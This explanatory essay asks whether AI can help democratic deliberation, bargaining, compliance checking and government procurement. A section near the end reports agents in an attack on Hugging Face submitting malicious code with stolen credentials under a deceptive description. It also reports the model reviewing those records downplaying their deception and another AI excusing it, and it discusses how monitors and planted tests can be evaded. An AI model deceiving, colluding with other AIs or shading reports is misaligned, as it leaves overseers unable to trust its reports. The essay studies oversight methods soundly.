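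The machine beat the human mediators by a modest margin, and they were amateurs. They also had no chance to revise their drafts after hearing criticism, as the machine did. Members preferred the machine's revised statement to its first one about two-thirds of the time. Seeing the criticisms contributed to this improvement, because revisions written without them did worse. The machine's speed may matter more than its margin of victory, since it wrote in seconds what took people several minutes.

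The discussions also changed some people's minds. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group for and against a proposal, and it grew by about 8 points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five changes that gap by 40 points, so the average effect was like one person changing sides in every five groups. Agreement also grew when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, but not when people only read and rated one another's opinions, so good mediation may matter more than whether a person or a machine provides it.

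The machine's drafts reflected minority views as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of groups on average and, by an analysis of the wording, their views had 29 per cent of the weight in first drafts and 36 per cent in revised ones. Members' opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Finally, 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity and other respects discussed nine questions in three weekly online sessions. On five of the questions, opinion moved in a consistent direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't move. The researchers found no sign that biased statements had caused the shifts.

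But the participants heard from no experts, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false. Nobody had to pay a tax or give up a job because of what the group agreed. The experiment showed that AI can help people find wording they all accept, which is easier than getting them to keep an agreement that requires sacrifices.

### From five people to a country

Taiwan had already used simpler software in real policymaking. In 2015, participants in a public consultation process called vTaiwan considered how the government should regulate the taxi company Uber. They posted short statements and voted on other people's, but couldn't reply to them, which limited quarrels. The software, Pol.is, grouped people who voted alike and highlighted statements that both supporters and opponents of Uber accepted, such as requiring proper insurance. The government drew on these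 when it wrote new rules. By 2018 vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, and about four-fifths had led to government action.

The agreement didn't end the dispute. Uber suspended its service in Taiwan in February 2017 over heavy fines and returned two months later, working with licensed car rental firms. The argument over compliance lasted well over a year, far longer than the weeks spent on consultation. The government was also free to ignore vTaiwan's results, and officials later used it less. Glen Weyl, in the lecture that Columbia University summarised, says the same logic inspired Community Notes, which adds a note to a social media post only if people with different perspectives find the note helpful. This makes the notes harder for one side to control, but it also keeps most proposed notes from appearing.

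In larger groups, people's time remains a limit however fast the AI is. If a thousand people each write 65 words, the average in the Habermas Machine experiments, one person needs more than four hours to read everything. AI can read it in seconds, but *Habermolt* points out that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Most will read only the AI's summary, so they have to trust it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* warns that a model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. Their simulated votes would then count for less, even under a voting rule that treats everyone equally.

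More recent trials have been less encouraging. In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, people said they preferred AI facilitators mainly because the discussion felt more inclusive, but neither surveys nor transcripts showed that participation had become more equal. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine's results with a survey of 1,850 Germans, in which people who were told that AI would help run a discussion were less willing to join and expected it to be worse. They hadn't seen any AI output, so they might change their minds after trying it, but a public assembly can't work if the people it needs won't attend.

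Some philosophers object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never said deliberation should be designed to produce consensus. A machine that searches for the most acceptable wording may hide a conflict that people ought to have. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing all its views. That answer works for a report to a minister, but not for a law, which has to choose one side.

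### Bargaining when both sides have secrets

AI can negotiate deals that were not previously worth anyone's time. In a 2021 pilot, the retailer Walmart had a chatbot negotiate with small suppliers that its buyers had no time for. The chatbot reached agreement with 64 per cent of them, against a target of 20 per cent, and saved Walmart an average of 1.5 per cent. Part of that saving presumably came at the suppliers' expense, so the pilot doesn't show what a chatbot could do if it were helping both sides.

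A neutral AI mediator could listen to each side in confidence and look for a deal, but both sides would have reason to lie to it. Suppose a seller would accept anything above £60,000 for a piece of land and a buyer would pay up to £80,000. A mediator that knew this could propose £70,000. But if the buyer claims a limit of £65,000 and the seller claims to need £75,000, the mediator finds no deal, and together they lose £20,000 of benefit. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side can be sure in advance that a worthwhile deal exists, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens without an outside subsidy. This theorem applies however clever the mediator is, although a cleverer one might reduce the losses, for instance by checking some of the claims.

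Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has suggested that personal AI agents could bargain with one another on a huge scale, replacing some formal rules. This would help most where the parties mainly lack the time to bargain. It would help less where developers disagree about whether AI progress should slow down at all, because lack of time isn't their main problem.

### Checking compliance and enforcing rules

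Rivals may hold back on AI development if each can confirm that the others are doing so, but inspection can expose valuable secrets. In 2025 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed using an AI model as a trusted go-between. It would process both parties' private information in a sealed computer system and reveal only an agreed answer, such as whether a training run had exceeded a limit. The operators could then erase the model's memory, which they couldn't do with a human inspector. Both sides would have to trust the model and the machine it ran on. The model could also check only the records it received, so a developer could pass inspection while training a second system in a hidden data centre.

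Monitoring can detect violations, but someone still has to punish them. In 2004, Brazil began using frequent satellite images to find illegal clearing in the Amazon and sending inspectors to newly damaged areas. Annual deforestation fell by more than 80 per cent by 2012, partly because of other policies introduced in the same period. It then nearly tripled by 2021 as governments weakened enforcement, although the satellites kept working. The White House accord of September 2026 has a similar gap in enforcement. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) notes that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Even a perfect AI auditor would have nobody outside the company to report to.

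AI can also make enforcement too easy. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* calls civil servants ballast, because a new president's orders often have no real effect until thousands of people change how they work. If AI did that work, a president could change the government's behaviour immediately. A democracy trying to keep up with AI might want that speed, but it would lose officials who could refuse an unlawful order.

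### Better decisions or better excuses?

The legal scholar Nick Caputo expects bureaucracy to survive powerful AI and perhaps grow with it. In his account, bureaucracy is how a large society notices things, thinks about them, makes decisions and remembers them, and AI could improve all four. AI could also make agencies more accountable by letting outsiders follow how they reach decisions.

The economist James Broughel disagrees. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), he argues that Caputo explains how AI could increase what agencies can do, but leaves out what their officials are trying to achieve. Suppose a minister wants a flood barrier built in a district where her party needs votes. An agency could use AI to compare a thousand sites and recommend the one that protects the most homes. But officials whose careers depend on pleasing her could use the same AI to argue for the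 site she wants, and better analysis would make their argument more convincing.

Broughel also thinks AI will worsen the information agencies receive. A detailed public comment on a proposed US regulation used to be expensive to write, so sending one was evidence that the sender knew something or had a lot at stake. Suppose ten engineers and 10,000 people with no special knowledge can all send expert-sounding comments for pennies. An official who reads 100 at random will probably see none from an engineer. Agencies may then discount all comments, and the engineers will stop writing them. Broughel compares this to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, where buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay enough for its owner to sell it. Fake comments were a problem even before modern AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments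 on a 2017 internet regulation were fabricated.

AI could repair some of this damage. If someone comments that a certain valve fails at 80 degrees, an agency can test the claim regardless of who wrote it. But it is hard to check a comment with only the claim that a rule would ruin a family business, so agencies may end up giving more weight to technical evidence than to personal hardship.

In a short reply, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and legal reforms are probably necessary, but thinks AI might help create those incentives. Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agencies' decisions directly. To do that in the flood barrier example, they would need to see the thousand comparisons as well as the polished case for the minister's site. Broughel wants reforms that hold agencies responsible for results, which would be harder to fake. An agency could publish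 how many homes it expects a barrier to protect, and auditors could compare that with what happens in the next flood. AI would make such comparisons easier, but someone would still have to require them.

### Buying what you cannot test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, provides some evidence on this dispute. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies. The purchases aren't a representative sample, but officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed said they lacked experts who could judge suppliers' proposals, struggled to decide how to test the systems, and found prices hard to understand. The army refused one supplier's price of about $300,000 a year per vehicle for AI targeting software in its new combat vehicles, which would have totalled more than $500 million a year.

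Some agencies bought systems without securing the right to check or use them properly. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to get an AI planning tool quickly, so it couldn't require the supplier to test the tool after the purchase. FEMA also bought a system that assessed storm damage from aerial photographs, but didn't obtain the rights it needed to share the results with state governments.

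Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs say ordinary federal contracts can take two years to award. If the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 100-fold in that time, so an agency that specified a particular model at the start would receive one that was badly out of date. Officials avoid this delay by ordering from existing contracts, but FEMA's experience shows that doing so can have drawbacks.

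The findings support both Caputo and Broughel. More expertise would help, and AI could provide some of it. But the four agencies did not systematically record what they had learned from their purchases because, they said, nobody required them to. Veterans Affairs dropped a tool for detecting signs of suicide risk in survey responses because the improvement did not justify the cost. It kept no record of the lessons, although it was buying several other AI systems for suicide prevention. AI could have written that record in minutes, so the obstacle was the one Broughel describes. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to change their policies.

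Some government buyers have done better. The team behind Maven, a military system that finds possible targets in images, gave small contracts to several suppliers and tested their products before making larger purchases. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, repeatedly runs the same tests on leading models from several companies, partly to find out whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

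### Asking a model about its own conduct

An institution that uses AI to keep up with AI may come to depend on the systems it is supposed to oversee. Wijk and colleagues faced this problem when they investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words long. Even at 750,000 words each, one person reading full-time would have needed about 36 years to read them. The investigators had only six days on site, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although some of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

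GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that a careful person probably wouldn't have made. It left a lot of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another AI agent review the case, it suggested that the first account might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, because other agents had approved it.

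The investigators saw no specific sign that the model had lied to them, but wrote that it might have done so without their noticing. They also wrote that they could not have completed the investigation in the time available without AI. An honest but careless model and a model protecting other AIs could produce very similar reports, and only an independent check can tell them apart.

### What independence costs

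Using models from several developers is the most obvious protection. It also guards against losing access, since an agency that relied entirely on Anthropic's Fable 5 would have been left without a model when the company withdrew it in June. But models from different developers can miss the same problems, and each additional model adds to the cost. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. Having a second model read the same records might double that. A government can afford this, but the developer may refuse to give a competitor's model access to its secrets.

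A public body could instead run models on its own computers with its own staff. It could then keep the records confidential and would not need the developer's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues admit they knew while drafting their report that it might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future. They say this affected some of their judgement calls, although they stand by their conclusions. A regulator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about this. But it would have to compete with AI companies for the experts GAO found to be scarce, and the models it could run itself would usually be weaker than the ones it was investigating. A weaker model can still be useful if it is less likely to deceive anyone. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the July investigators, showed with colleagues in 2023 how a weaker, trusted model could pick out a stronger model's most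 suspicious work for people to inspect.

People can also check a random sample of an AI reviewer's reports themselves. Suppose they recheck 100 out of 1,300. If 2 per cent of the reports are false, they have about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the reviewer lies in only one report, about the agent that matters most, the chance of finding it is below 8 per cent. Random checks are therefore good at catching carelessness but likely to miss a rare, deliberate lie. They are also slow, because the July records made little sense without a lot of context. If each check took four hours, 100 would take one person ten weeks.

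Checkers are more likely to catch the reviewer's failures if they concentrate on the most important records and plant invented cases of wrongdoing to see whether the reviewer reports them. Planted cases work only if the reviewer can't recognise them, and AI models are getting better at telling tests from real use. It is probably best to have different models read everything and people choose what to recheck. This would be slower and more expensive than trusting one model, so an institution in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

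### Who gains most from the same tools?

The Habermas Machine predicts how each member of a group will rank each possible statement. A committee chair who wants to rig the order of votes needs the same kind of prediction. The machine's designers use these predictions to find the statement with the broadest support, but a manipulator could use them to find one that splits the majority. Bargaining tools could also be used for good or ill, since they could help companies agree on safety limits or fix prices.

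Governments can misuse these tools too. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that dictators have usually had to choose between capable subordinates, who might overthrow them, and loyal ones, who govern badly. He and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI could free dictators from this choice by monitoring subordinates more closely or replacing them. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that AI could make a state powerful enough to crush its citizens' freedom, or could empower companies and other groups so much that the state loses its legitimacy.

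Tools that anyone can use tend to favour whoever adopts them first. A company or a criminal can start using a new model on the day it is released, while a government agency may need two years to award a contract. So on present evidence, general improvements in AI's ability to draft, predict and persuade probably help competitors and manipulators before they help the institutions that restrain them.

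Verification is the most promising exception. A system that lets two developers prove to each other that they have stopped a training run is of little use to a developer that wants to race in secret. It could make restraint safer even if both sides had it, whereas two equally good persuaders mostly cancel each other out. But companies have less reason to build verification tools than better chatbots, because the builder would bear most of the cost while everyone shared the benefits. These tools may therefore need public money.
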